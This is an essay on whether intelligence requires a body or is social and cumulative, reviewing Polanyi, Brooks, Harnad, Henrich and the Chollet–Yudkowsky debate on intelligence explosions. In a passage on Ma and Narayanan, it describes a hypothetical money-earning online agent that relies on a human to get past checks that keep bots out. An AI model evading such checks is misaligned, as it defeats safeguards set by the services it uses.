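Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, observed that people know more than they can tell. One of his examples was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to the left steers left, and the turn pushes her upright again. If she leans at an angle *θ* and travels at speed *v*, the radius of the turn she needs is

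*r* = *v*² / (*g* tan *θ*)

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At half the speed, she must turn four times as tightly. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and a beginner who memorises it will still fall off.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used similar observations against the artificial intelligence of the 1960s and 1970s, in which programmers tried to write down knowledge as facts and rules. Combined, the two men's argument goes roughly like this:

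1. Much human intelligence is know-how that people can't state as rules.
2. Rules couldn't replace it, because knowing when a rule applies is also a skill. Drivers should slow down near children, but a driver has to judge whether a child on a balcony counts. If that judgement needed another rule, so would the use of that rule, and so on.
3. People acquire know-how by practising with their bodies in the world.
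4. A computer has only explicit rules, and no body to practise with.
5. So a computer can't have the know-how on which human intelligence depends.

Premise 4 accurately describes the programs Dreyfus had in mind, but not neural networks. A network learns from examples and stores what it learns as a very large collection of numbers, which nobody wrote and which are hard to read as rules. Its engineers can't explain how it recognises a face, just as the cyclist can't explain how she stays up.

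In a 1988 essay, Dreyfus and his brother Stuart argued that a neural network would generalise from its experience as people do only if it shared human needs and had a human-like body that could be injured. This may well be right, but it makes the body necessary only for human-like intelligence. A network that generalised in some other way might do better or worse than people. For intelligence in general, Dreyfus's argument supports only the causal claim.

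Polanyi's position looks stronger in Doede's essay *Polanyi in the Face of Transhumanism*. The mathematician Laplace imagined a mind that knows the state of every atom and can calculate the whole future. Polanyi held that such a mind would understand "precisely nothing". Doede argues that a mind with no needs or passions has no reason to pay more attention to a person than to an equal mass of anything else. He concludes that uploading must fail, because the engineers would first have to translate all the body's tacit knowledge into explicit code.

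But copying something doesn't require understanding it. A photocopier reproduces a letter in a language that nobody in the office can read, and an uploader would similarly try to copy a brain's structure without extracting its rules. Laplace's mind ignores people because Polanyi gave it no interest in them. Somebody who wanted to know about people could program it to search for them in the same data. Polanyi could answer that the interest would then belong to the programmer, but that is an argument about whose purposes a machine has, and the machine would still find the people.

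Polanyi also gave the natural body less importance than this suggests. He wrote that "[l]ittle of our mind lives in our natural body", because people absorb tools and languages until they work as extensions of themselves. Doede thinks Polanyi would have had some sympathy for moderate transhumanists, who want to keep their bodies and add to them.

### Robots that look instead of planning

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had a more practical complaint. A typical robot of the 1970s took a picture of a room, built a detailed internal model of it, planned a route through the model, and only then moved. It was slow, and it got into trouble if somebody moved a chair in the meantime. In his 1991 paper "Intelligence without representation", Brooks argued for a different approach:

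1. Single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and insects about 450 million years ago, but people have had writing for only about 5,000 years.
2. The time evolution took to produce an ability is a rough guide to how hard the ability is to produce.
3. So sensing and moving in a changing world are the hard part of intelligence, and reasoning is fairly simple once a creature can do them.
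4. A creature that can sense the world doesn't need a complete internal model of it, because it can look again.
5. So researchers should begin with complete robots that sense and act, and add abilities one at a time.

His robots consisted of layers, each connecting sensors to motors. An early one called Allen had three. The bottom layer used sonar to steer away from obstacles, and stopped the robot if something was directly ahead. The next layer picked a new direction at random every ten seconds or so, so the robot wandered. The top layer looked for a distant open space and steered the robot toward it, overriding the random choice. All three ran at once. A higher layer could replace or block signals in a lower one, but if the higher layer failed, the lower one carried on. No part of the robot contained a map of the room or a complete plan.

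Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Reason*, named situatedness and embodiment as the two central ideas of this work. Situatedness means that the robot deals with the world in front of it rather than with a description of it. The approach produced robots that could cope with a busy office, which was an achievement at the time. The best-known of them, Herbert, wandered around the laboratory collecting empty drink cans, but by 1998 nobody had recorded it completing the whole task without a mistake. Engineers found that the higher layers of the robots' control systems interfered with the lower ones, so a small change to the bottom layer could disrupt all the layers above it.

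Premise 2 is the weakest. Reasoning was not a goal of evolution, and an ability might appear late because few animals had any use for it. Premise 3 has held up better, and Moravec agreed with much of it. Computers manage chess and mathematics more easily than grasping a cup, which researchers call Moravec's paradox.

Brooks's conclusion is advice about research, so it supports the claim that a body is a useful aid. He also retreated from the most radical reading of his title. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* (Jordanous, 2020) quotes his later explanation that a robot may contain "representations which are partial models of the world". He accepted a metal robot as a sufficient body, and nothing in his argument requires a body of flesh.

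### How symbols get their meaning

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave the problem of grounding its standard form:

1. A computer program manipulates symbols according to their shapes, whatever they mean.
2. Defining a symbol with other symbols doesn't give it a meaning, which is why a Hungarian dictionary is no help to someone who knows no Hungarian. (Harnad's example was a Chinese–Chinese dictionary.)
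3. So some symbols must get their meaning from something other than symbols.
4. In people, the senses provide this. A child learns to tell horses from everything else she sees, and this ability connects the word "horse" with horses.
5. So a system that understands its own symbols must have a similar connection to the things they stand for.

Harnad thought that only a basic stock of words needs direct grounding in experience, and that other words can get their grounding from definitions that use these. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes, and who hears that a zebra is a striped horse, can identify a zebra the first time she sees one.

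According to this argument, meaning requires some kind of sensory connection, though a robot could have one. Harnad said that grounding was a problem for theories of the mind, and that an engineer who wanted only performance from a machine had no reason to insist that its symbols mean anything to the machine. But he suspected that grounding would improve performance, especially in robots.

Harnad has since applied the argument to large language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text. According to *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026), Harnad thinks that training such a model on pictures as well only swaps the Chinese–Chinese dictionary for a Chinese–image one, because the images reach the model as statistical encodings. But the retina also encodes light as electrical signals, so encoding alone can't explain any difference between seeing a horse and storing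 pictures of horses.

In *The Embodied Mind* (1991), Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch argued that perception is something an organism does, by moving and finding out how its sensations change. One of their examples was an experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein, who raised kittens in the dark and let them see only while in an apparatus where one kitten walked around pulling a small carriage and another rode in it. Both saw much the same things. After a few weeks, the kittens that had walked behaved normally, but those that had ridden bumped into objects and fell over edges as if they were blind.

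The passenger kittens also had living bodies, but they couldn't control what they saw. The experiment is therefore better evidence that perception needs interaction than that it needs a living body. The result may also not apply to other kinds of intelligence, since kittens' brains evolved to develop in this way.

Varela and his colleagues thought that life mattered as well. Sugar is food for a bacterium because of how the bacterium keeps itself alive, and they thought meaning arises from such needs. They therefore held that cognition strictly requires a body, but partly because of how they defined cognition. If cognition is defined as the embodied action of a living thing, then a machine that designs better machines isn't engaged in cognition. A Singularitarian can agree not to call it cognition and still expect such a machine to be built.

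### Life and feeling

The neurologist Antonio Damasio studied patients with damage to a part of the frontal lobes behind the forehead. They still reasoned well in tests but made terrible decisions about their lives. One of them, offered two dates for his next appointment, spent most of half an hour listing reasons for and against each. Damasio argued that the patients had lost bodily signals he called somatic markers. When an option has turned out badly before, a person normally feels something like a sinking stomach at the thought of it, and so drops it before deliberate reasoning begins.

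Damasio's group tested the idea with a card game. In two of the four decks, every card paid $100, but occasional penalties added up to $1,250 over ten cards, for an average loss of $25 a card. In the other two, every card paid $50 and the penalties came to $250, for an average gain of $25. Healthy players gradually moved to the better decks, and their palms began to sweat before they reached for a bad one. The patients didn't sweat in advance and kept choosing the bad decks. In 2004 Tiago Maia and James McClelland questioned Damasio's interpretation. When they interviewed healthy players more carefully, most who were choosing well could already say which decks were better, so they might not have needed a bodily hunch.

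The neuroscientist Anil Seth has used a related idea to argue against conscious machines, most fully in "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism" (2025). On his account the brain constantly predicts and regulates the state of the body, and emotions and the sense of being a self come from this regulation. With Damasio's results added, the argument runs as follows:

1. A living body has to keep its temperature, blood sugar and so on within narrow limits, or it dies.
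2. Feelings register how well it is doing, which is why things matter to it.
3. People decide badly without such feelings.
4. Conscious experience grows out of the same regulation.
5. A computer isn't alive and has no such body to regulate.
6. So a computer has no experiences, and nothing matters to it.

Seth presents the link between life and consciousness as likely, not proven. Dan Bruiger is less cautious. In *Should Machines Be Tools or Tool-Users?* (2018), he maintains that even a robot "is not an organism and is not embodied". An organism produces and repairs itself and has a body shaped by a long evolutionary history, whereas a robot makes things for somebody else. He describes pain as a memo the brain sends itself about damaged tissue, which could have no meaning in a system with no tissue to protect.

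Even if Seth's argument is sound, its conclusion is about experience, not performance, and he himself treats intelligence and consciousness as separate. The usual analogy for his view shows why this distinction matters. A simulated rainstorm makes nothing wet, and a simulated brain may likewise feel nothing, but a simulated calculation gives a real answer. If designing a better machine is more like a calculation than a rainstorm, a system could do it without being alive.

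Only premise 3 concerns ability. Damasio's patients had brains that normally use bodily signals to make decisions, and they decided badly when the signals stopped. This doesn't show that a system built to work without such signals would also decide badly. Chess programs choose moves by assigning numbers to positions, and they can beat every human player. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, describe survival as "just a difficult and long-spanning goal", for which a sufficiently complex digital goal could substitute.

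Bruiger replies that a machine that doesn't maintain itself has only its programmer's values. That may be true, but it doesn't limit what the machine can achieve, just as not caring about a case doesn't stop a good lawyer from winning it.

### The argument from the only examples we have

Two papers published in January 2026 give opposite answers to whether intelligence requires a body. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a report on a workshop of neuroscientists and engineers, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) hypothesise that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence but may not be sufficient. They point out that the only agents everyone agrees are intelligent have bodies, and that the complex behaviour of octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees is continuous with that of humans.

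Every one of those agents is also mostly water, so we can't conclude that the body is necessary and the water isn't without knowing what the body contributes. Fellous and colleagues suggest that an agent that explores its surroundings, changes them, and is changed by them has the experience it needs to understand them. They also think that sensing pain and pleasure could give machines artificial emotions, which would improve algorithms that are now "purely cognitive". These are plausible reasons to build such agents, but they show only that interaction and emotion would help, which is a weaker claim than the hypothesis.

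They add that embodiment may be the key to moving from "simulated" general intelligence, which language models may already have, to "actual" general intelligence. They don't say which tasks only the actual kind could do. If there are none, the distinction doesn't affect what a superintelligence could accomplish.

Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, make a more defensible claim. They list embodiment and language among the ingredients of the most distinctive human achievements, such as symphonies and scientific theories, and they attribute the present limits of chatbots to the lack of a body and an apparent lack of awareness. Even if they are right about how humans came to write symphonies, it remains an open question whether something without a body could write one.

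In July 2026 Bakshi, a lawyer in New Delhi, reviewed the evidence for a list of twenty-three constraints on general intelligence. He rates embodiment "more contested" than grounding or causal reasoning, and says the claim that no disembodied system could be generally intelligent "goes beyond the available evidence". But his method was to keep a constraint only if every general intelligence would need it, and by that standard he should have removed embodiment from the list or marked it as undecided.

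Bakshi's more moderate position is that bodily experience gives people concepts that training on language alone can't provide. He draws on George Lakoff and Mark Johnson, who trace abstract ideas to physical ones, as when we speak of "grasping" an argument. He admits that some robots now learn from real movement, but objects that they reverse the order in which a child learns, taking their concepts from text and pictures on the internet before learning to move. The order does differ, but people can learn to read music before or after they learn to play, and it takes evidence to show that the order matters in the end.

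### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan accept that symbols need grounding, and deny that grounding needs a body. They begin with five established definitions of intelligence, among them the ability to achieve goals in many environments and the efficiency with which a learner acquires new skills. They then argue:

1. Anything that has motivation, can predict, understands cause and effect, and learns from experience is intelligent on all five definitions.
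2. Prediction needs no grounding, since a language model can predict text from statistics alone.
3. Motivation needs grounding, because a system can't rank states as better or worse just by shuffling symbols. So does learning from experience, which depends on the same ranking.
4. Understanding causes requires acting in an environment with consistent rules and observing the result, but the environment can be digital.
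5. So intelligence requires grounding, but it doesn't require a body.

Ma and Narayanan's argument supports their claim that intelligence doesn't need a body better than their claim that it needs grounding. To establish the first, they need only describe one possible intelligent system without a body, but to establish the second they would also have to rule out every way of being intelligent without grounding. Premise 1 is only that the four properties are enough for intelligence, so it leaves open whether something could satisfy a definition of intelligence without them. Singularitarians need only the claim about the body.

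That half also has a gap. Ma and Narayanan support it with programs that play Go, predict protein structures or discover algorithms. Each shows some of the four properties in a narrow field, but this doesn't prove that one bodiless system could have all four across the range of things people do. To fill the gap, they imagine a language model that runs on a server, keeps notes in files, writes its own tools and tries to earn a set sum of money online by a deadline. It might sell code fixes or small programs, track which work pays best, and do more of that. A cooperative human transfers money and gets past the checks that keep bots out, but contributes no ideas. The agent relies on the human's hands, so one could object that it has borrowed a body. But it hasn't borrowed the human's intelligence, just as an executive who dictates all her letters hasn't borrowed her secretary's.

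Ma and Narayanan define embodiment as "spatial presence in the physical world". A server has this too. They answer that an agent's computation doesn't depend on any particular hardware, because another computer could run the same program with the same result. But engineers can also move a robot's control program into an identical robot, and nobody concludes that the robot has no body. The robot and the agent differ instead in their environments, since the robot deals with floors and cups and the agent with files and websites.

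Whether "grounding" adds anything new depends on whose definition of a body one uses. Fellous and colleagues allow an embodied system to be "physical, biological, or simulated", as long as it has sensors, can act on its surroundings, persists through time, and has a form subject to the physics of its world. The table applies the definitions to five cases.

| System | Embodied for Bruiger? | Embodied for Fellous and colleagues? | Embodied for Ma and Narayanan? | Grounded for Ma and Narayanan? |
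|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robot that learns from its falls | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A simulated animal in a simulated landscape | No | Yes | Only virtually | Yes |
| A software agent that works online | No | Probably not | No | Yes |
| A program that predicts text and never acts | No | No | No | Left open |

The two papers of January 2026 disagree mainly about software agents, which get feedback from their actions but have no shape or weight and never collide with anything. Grounding without a body is therefore a distinct idea, though the dispute is narrower than the papers' conclusions suggest. A defender of embodiment could reconcile the two positions by counting an agent's files and tools as a kind of body. Intelligence would then need a body, but a superintelligence in a data centre would have one.

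The table also shows why the arguments for embodiment don't combine into a single strong argument. The right sort of robot would meet Brooks's and Harnad's requirements, but Bruiger wouldn't count any robot as embodied. Evidence that robots learn well by acting therefore doesn't support the claim that only living things can think.

Ma and Narayanan have a similar problem with the word "grounding". They require symbols to refer to a reality outside the symbols, and rewards to reflect usefulness in the real world. Yet one of their examples of learning without a body is a program that mastered chess by playing against itself. If the rules of chess count as an external reality, almost any program with a scoring rule is grounded. If they don't, the chess program doesn't support the argument. Ma and Narayanan also leave open whether text alone can ground meaning, a question that experiments with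 language models can help answer to some extent.

One reply to the objection that digital environments carry too little information is that sampling a continuous signal at more than twice its highest frequency can capture it completely. Human hearing stops at about 20,000 cycles per second, so the 44,100 samples per second on a compact disc are enough. This answers the worry about detail but not Polanyi's objection, because a perfect recording of a violin won't teach anybody how to hold the bow.

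They concede more about physical intuition. They think a system could in principle learn it from images and sound, but admit that this would be extremely inefficient and that a body "may be the only tractable way". They also expect artificial intelligence to arise first in embodied systems. They can make these concessions because they count a system as intelligent if it masters its own environment, even if it doesn't know how to carry a full cup across a room. A superintelligence has to exceed people in nearly every cognitive field, so a Singularitarian who borrows their argument must either explain how the machine would acquire physical intuition or argue that such intuition isn't cognitive.

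## The view that intelligence is social and cumulative

Even with a good body and sharp senses, a robot or a person would know very little if they had to find everything out for themselves. Cassava root, for example, can poison people with cyanide. Collins (2016), in *Henrich’s The Secret of Our Success*, describes how South American peoples who have eaten it for generations grate, scrape, separate, wash and boil it, and then wait. The harm from skipping these steps takes years to appear, so a cook who experimented would struggle to learn which ones mattered. The Portuguese took the plant to West Africa without the method for preparing it, and people there still suffer from the poisoning.

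Most cooks who prepare cassava correctly can't explain why the method works, and no single cook devised it. Joseph Henrich, the Harvard anthropologist whose book Collins was reviewing, uses such cases to argue that human intellectual power lies in groups and inherited culture. Henrich (2016) put it this way in the slides for a talk: "It's not our intelligence." People copy one another accurately and live in large, connected populations, so small improvements accumulate over generations. The psychologist Michael Tomasello calls this the cultural ratchet.

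Good defined his ultraintelligent machine by comparison with the cleverest individual. If Henrich is right, even the cleverest individual is not very capable alone, so this is a low standard.

### Toddlers, apes and the size of brains

In 2007 Esther Herrmann, Tomasello and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Some tasks were physical, such as tracking a reward hidden under one of several moving cups, judging which of two quantities was larger, or choosing a tool that would work. Others were social, such as copying a demonstrated solution or following a person's gaze. On the physical tasks the children and the chimpanzees each got about 68 percent right, and the orangutans 59 percent. On the social tasks the children got 74 percent right, and the apes 33 to 36 percent.

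At that age, children are no better than chimpanzees at dealing with objects, but much better at learning from people. This fits the view that social learning comes first and culture supplies much of the rest. Frans de Waal and other primatologists objected that every participant had a human tester. The apes, unlike the children, were dealing with another species, which could lower their social scores without affecting how well they followed a cup. The experiment also can't show why people later become so much better with objects. Culture may explain it, but so may brain development, which continues for years.

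Henrich also cites a chimpanzee that beat university students at remembering where digits had flashed on a screen. That comparison is weaker because the chimpanzee had practised for a long time and the students hadn't. In 2010 Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson gave two students enough practice, and both did substantially better than the chimpanzee.

A related theory, the social brain hypothesis, is that primates evolved large brains because group life is hard to keep track of. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar proposed it in the 1990s to explain his finding that primate species living in larger groups had a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain, relative to the rest of the brain. A group of *n* animals contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so a group of 5 has 10 relationships to follow and a group of 50 has 1,225.

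In 2017 Alex DeCasien, Scott Williams and James Higham repeated the comparison with more than 140 species, over three times as many as earlier studies used. After allowing for body size and for how closely the species were related, they found that diet predicted brain size but group size did not. Fruit-eaters had brains about 25 percent larger than leaf-eaters of the same size. Fruit provides more energy than leaves, and an animal that lives on it has to remember where and when it ripens. Dunbar's defenders can reply that his theory was about the neocortex, while DeCasien and her colleagues measured the whole brain. Another team found in the same year that such results change with the data set, so the link between group size and intelligence remains unsettled.

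### Reasoning in company

Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on its back? Most people choose E, or E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while the 4 is consistent with the rule whatever letter is behind it.

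David Moshman and Molly Geil gave students a problem of this kind in 1998. Only 9 percent of those working alone solved it, but 75 percent of groups of five or six did. If each member had a 9 percent chance and a group always adopted the right answer when anyone had it, about 43 percent of groups of six would succeed (1 − 0.91⁶). The groups did much better than that, so discussion seems to have produced right answers that no member had beforehand.

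Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber explain such results by proposing that reasoning evolved for argument, to help people persuade others and avoid being fooled by them. On this view, people produce weak, one-sided arguments for their own opinions but judge other people's arguments strictly, so somebody who reasons alone has nobody to catch her mistakes. The theory fits the card problem well because a correct solution is easy to recognise once somebody explains it. Groups do less well where no answer can be shown to be correct, and people who already agree can talk one another into more extreme opinions.

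Anita Woolley and colleagues asked in 2010 whether groups have a general intelligence of their own. They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, varied tasks such as solving puzzles, brainstorming and dividing limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and a single statistical factor accounted for more than 40 percent of the variation. The factor was only weakly related to the members' average intelligence. It was higher in groups whose members were good at reading emotion in photographs of eyes, and in groups where nobody dominated the conversation.

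Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta got a very different result in 2017. In three studies with 312 people, individual IQ explained about 80 percent of the differences between groups, and taking turns made no detectable difference. In 2021 Christoph Riedl, Woolley and others pooled 22 studies with more than 5,000 participants and found the general factor again. The evidence that some groups are better than others across many tasks is therefore reasonably good, but the more striking claim that members' intelligence hardly matters is much less secure.

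### Geniuses and butterflies

Henrich's best-known argument is a thought experiment about two large populations, Geniuses and Butterflies. *Book Review*, an essay in the online newsletter Living Ideas, quotes it at length. Each Genius has a 1 in 10 chance of inventing a useful device during her life and has one friend to learn from. Each Butterfly has a 1 in 1,000 chance and ten friends. A friend who has the device passes it on half the time.

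Let *p* be the share of Geniuses who have the device once that share has settled down. A Genius either invents it or, in the other nine cases out of ten, may learn it from her friend:

*p* = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5*p*

This gives *p* = 0.1/0.55, or about 18 percent. A Butterfly goes without only if she fails to invent the device and all ten friends fail to pass it on:

1 − *p* = 0.999 × (1 − 0.5*p*)¹⁰

Here *p* is about 99.9 percent. Nearly all the Butterflies have the device and most Geniuses don't, even though the Geniuses are a hundred times as inventive and the Butterflies only ten times as sociable.

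This happens because the device's spread depends on the number of friends multiplied by the chance that each one passes the device on. If the product is below 1, each owner passes the device to fewer than one other person on average, and it dies out unless people keep reinventing it. If the product is above 1, the device can keep spreading without being reinvented, and a larger product brings the final share of owners closer to everybody. The product is 0.5 for the Geniuses and 5 for the Butterflies. The same threshold appeared in Good's explosion, where improvements faded if *r* was below 1.

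As Collins notes, the result depends on the numbers one puts in. The table changes them.

| Population | Friends | Chance that a friend passes it on | Share who end up with the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geniuses | 1 | 1 in 2 | 18% |
| Butterflies | 10 | 1 in 2 | 99.9% |
| Butterflies | 2 | 1 in 2 | 6% |
| Butterflies | 3 | 1 in 2 | 76% |
| Geniuses | 3 | 1 in 2 | 81% |
| Butterflies | 10 | 1 in 20 | 0.2% |
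| Geniuses | 1 | 1 in 20 | 10% |

When the device is hard to teach, as in the last two rows, the Geniuses win easily. The example is also more about how an invention spreads than how it is discovered. If no Butterfly could invent the device, *p* would be zero no matter how many friends they had.

Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart*, answer the point about discovery with cases of multiple invention. More than one person came up with calculus, the radio, the telephone and the theory of natural selection, which suggests that the necessary ideas were already circulating and someone was bound to combine them. This is good evidence that Newton was replaceable, but the person who could replace him was Leibniz, who was not an average person either.

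Collins raises another difficulty. People in small-scale societies may know 3,000 to 5,000 words, while a typical American 17-year-old knows 40,000 to 60,000. If brains evolved to hold the culture around them, it isn't clear why they evolved the capacity to hold so much more.

Suppose the Geniuses are copies of a computer program. Each can have thousands of friends and share files with them without error. That accuracy could matter a great deal. In a simulation in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, populations whose members already learned from one another began to accumulate culture under a wide range of conditions only when learners copied with more than 85 percent accuracy. For populations that started out learning alone, the figure was close to 100 percent. Computers routinely achieve such accuracy, which people find hard. So although Henrich's argument makes a lone brain look weak, it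 also makes a population of machines look formidable.

An AI agent's copies don't automatically learn what it learns on a job. The agent has to write the lesson down where they will read it, or engineers have to train it into them. Copies may also be too much alike. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* names three things that drive innovation in a population: how connected people are, how accurately they copy, and how much their ideas differ. Machines could easily have the first two and lack the third. If 101 advisers are each right 60 percent of the time, a majority vote will be right about 98 percent of the time if they make their mistakes independently, but only 60 percent of the time if they are copies that all make the same mistakes.

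### Civilisation as the thing that improves itself

François Chollet, an AI researcher known for the programming library Keras, turned the social view into an argument against an intelligence explosion in a 2017 essay. It runs roughly like this:

1. All known intelligence is specialised for a particular body, upbringing and environment. A mathematical result called the "no free lunch" theorem shows that no method beats chance across all possible problems.
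2. What limits people is mainly their surroundings and not their brains. A gifted child born 10,000 years ago never learned to read, and people with very high IQs today don't take over the world.
3. Most human problem-solving ability is stored outside brains, in books, tools and institutions.
4. So civilisation will produce superhuman AI, and a single AI could no more build its own successor than a single person could.
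5. Civilisation has been improving itself for a long time, and bottlenecks have kept its progress roughly linear.
6. So there will be no explosion.

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made a similar case in "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter", a 2021 essay in the *New Yorker*. In *Until Its Time Comes*, a reply that accepts most of the essay, de Vries quotes its central claim that recursive self-improvement happens "not at the level of individuals but at the level of human civilization". Chiang's example was a compiler, a program that translates the code people write into instructions that a machine can run. Suppose a programmer designs a better compiler and translates it with her old one. The new compiler produces fast programs but is itself slow, because the old one made it. She then has it translate its own code, which produces a fast version. If she does this again, she gets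 the same program back, so any further progress requires somebody to have a new idea.

The example shows that a program doesn't keep improving just because it can work on itself. But a compiler only translates its own design and can't revise it. By definition, Good's machine can revise its design, so the example doesn't settle whether anybody could build one.

Yudkowsky answered Chollet almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI is the later name of the Singularity Institute.) On the theorem he has much the better of it. "No free lunch" averages over all possible worlds, most of which contain no patterns to learn. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a coin that may be biased. Laplace's rule says that after *M* heads and *N* tails, the chance of heads on the next toss is

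(*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule gives a probability of about two thirds that the next toss will be heads. Somebody who always says 73 percent will do well with a coin that has that bias, but Laplace's rule can learn the bias of any coin. A person can also notice that heads and tails are strictly alternating, which the rule would miss. In a world that has regularities, each of these predictors is more general than the one before, and the theorem doesn't show that people are the most general predictors possible.

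Yudkowsky also responds persuasively to Chollet's argument about people with high IQs. All humans have nearly the same kind of brain, so the differences among them are weak evidence of what a very different mind could do. A chimpanzee who reasoned as Chollet does could conclude from the failures of the cleverest chimpanzees that nobody would ever walk on the Moon.

Chollet had cited feral children, who grow up without human company and never fully acquire language. Yudkowsky compares their case to human vision. The visual part of the brain needs light to develop, but the light doesn't contain the plans for it. Evolution relied on light, which was always present. This makes feral children weaker evidence of how much intelligence a culture stores. It doesn't affect the example of the cassava recipe, which is stored in the culture.

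Yudkowsky cites Go against the claim that no single system can outdo a civilisation. People had accumulated knowledge of the game over many centuries, but AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules and played against itself, passed the best human players in three days. He also mentions a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online with the help of four chess masters. A thousand human brains evidently don't add up to a mind a thousand times as powerful, and Yudkowsky blames the slowness of speech. But Kasparov had spent his life studying other people's games, so his win isn't evidence that a player can do without a chess culture.

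Go is a favourable case for Yudkowsky because a computer can play millions of games against itself and find out who won each one. A chemist testing a drug has to wait for the mice. How fast machines could improve themselves depends partly on how much of research resembles Go. Yudkowsky guessed that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster, progress might speed up fiftyfold. If thinking takes up a share *f* of research time and everything else runs at its old pace, the speed-up is

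1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/1000)

For this to reach 50, thinking would have to take up about 98 percent of the time. If researchers spent half their time waiting for experiments, progress wouldn't double. Yudkowsky expected faster researchers to choose smaller experiments, which would reduce the waiting, but neither he nor Chollet measured by how much.

Yudkowsky answers the point about the pace of civilisation by arguing that the world economy has grown exponentially for a long time. He largely agrees that recent science has advanced at a steady rate, but he attributes this to human bureaucracies obstructing their own work, a problem he wouldn't expect "within a single unified agent". However, an AI that runs as thousands of cooperating copies would also have to divide up work and settle disagreements, and might develop bureaucracies of its own.

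He also doubts that the word "individual" adds anything to Chollet's description of the theory. He says that a hundred agents pursuing a goal coherently would have the same practical consequences as one. This is a strong reply to the social view in general, because even if intelligence belongs to groups, an explosion could still happen in a group of machines. Chollet's objection about bottlenecks still stands, because it applies to groups and individuals alike, but for the same reason it depends little on whether intelligence is social.

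### Definitions built around a single mind

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose term for AI that can do roughly as wide a range of things as people can. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, examine how researchers define AGI and find that many take individualism for granted. Some assume that only a single person or system can have intelligence. Many also test each system alone, even if they have no theory about what kind of thing can be intelligent.

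One of their examples of testing individual agents is a 2019 paper by Chollet, who had argued two years earlier that human intelligence lies mostly in civilisation. The two positions are consistent, since a measure can be useful without capturing everything about intelligence, but the example shows how natural it is to test one system at a time.

Bostrom, one of the most influential writers on superintelligence, is the main exception to the criticism that Singularitarians imagine only solitary minds. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he counts firms, gossip networks, academic communities and humanity as a whole among the things that can be intelligent, and he says that a machine's rivals include all of humanity working together.

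Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think AI would probably look very different if researchers had aimed at collective intelligence, though they admit it is hard to say how. They are criticizing people's choices about which technologies to build, and do not claim a limit on what a system can do. Even a test of a single system may require social abilities. They mention a proposal by Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar to test whether an AI can turn $100,000 into $1 million within a few months, which it could do only by dealing with customers, suppliers or other investors.

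In a 2025 article in *Science*, Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue that large AI models are "cultural and social technologies", comparable to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, rather than single minds. A market price summarises what millions of buyers and sellers know, though none of them knows it all. A large language model similarly summarises what millions of people have written and makes it available to others, much as a library does, so it may make little sense to ask whether the model is cleverer than a person.

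The comparison with libraries explains where a model's knowledge comes from, but it is less useful for describing what a model can do once engineers let it write programs, run them and act on the results, which libraries don't do. Henrich's argument also makes it hard to use the comparison as reassurance. If people owe most of their abilities to inherited words, numbers and methods, then a system trained on much of that inheritance might be expected to acquire many of those abilities.

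### An explosion of many minds

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) take the social view further in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They say that an intelligence explosion has already begun. But they think it is "almost certainly wrong" that it will take place in a single machine that improves itself until it is godlike. They expect intelligence to grow the way a city does, among billions of people and eventually trillions of AI agents.

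Their main argument is that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new kinds of social organisation, not from better individual brains. Primates formed larger groups, language let knowledge build up across generations, and writing and bureaucracy let people coordinate over periods longer than a lifetime. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand what the accounts did for the economy, so the system was in a sense more intelligent than he was. They think AI will continue this pattern. An agent with a difficult task can already copy itself, give each copy part of the work and combine the results.

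The primate step in this history is doubtful. Evans and colleagues write that primate intelligence grew with group size, not with the difficulty of the habitat, but they cite only Dunbar, and DeCasien and her colleagues found nearly the opposite. The later steps are more convincing, but they happened under conditions that needn't apply to machines. A Sumerian couldn't enlarge his brain or copy his memory into his apprentice, so he could get further only by joining with other people. Engineers can connect machines and also make each one larger.

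It is also unclear how plural this future would be. Ten thousand copies of one model, all working for the same company towards the same goal, fit both the description of an agent that divides and recombines and Yudkowsky's description of a single agency. An enemy has good reason to treat an army as one thing, however many soldiers it has. For most practical purposes, a society differs from a single mind in that its members have different aims and can refuse to cooperate.

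Evans and colleagues seem to see this, because they recommend institutions in which AI systems with different purposes check one another and people keep some of the roles. For example, a labour department's AI might examine a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination. But if somebody has to design these checks, a future without them is possible, which weakens their complaint that policies against a single dominant AI may target something that will never exist.

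### Conversation inside one model

Some of their confidence comes from an experiment that two of them had published a couple of months earlier on reasoning models, which are LLMs that write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Engineers train these models by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour leads to a reward, such as one given for a correct answer.

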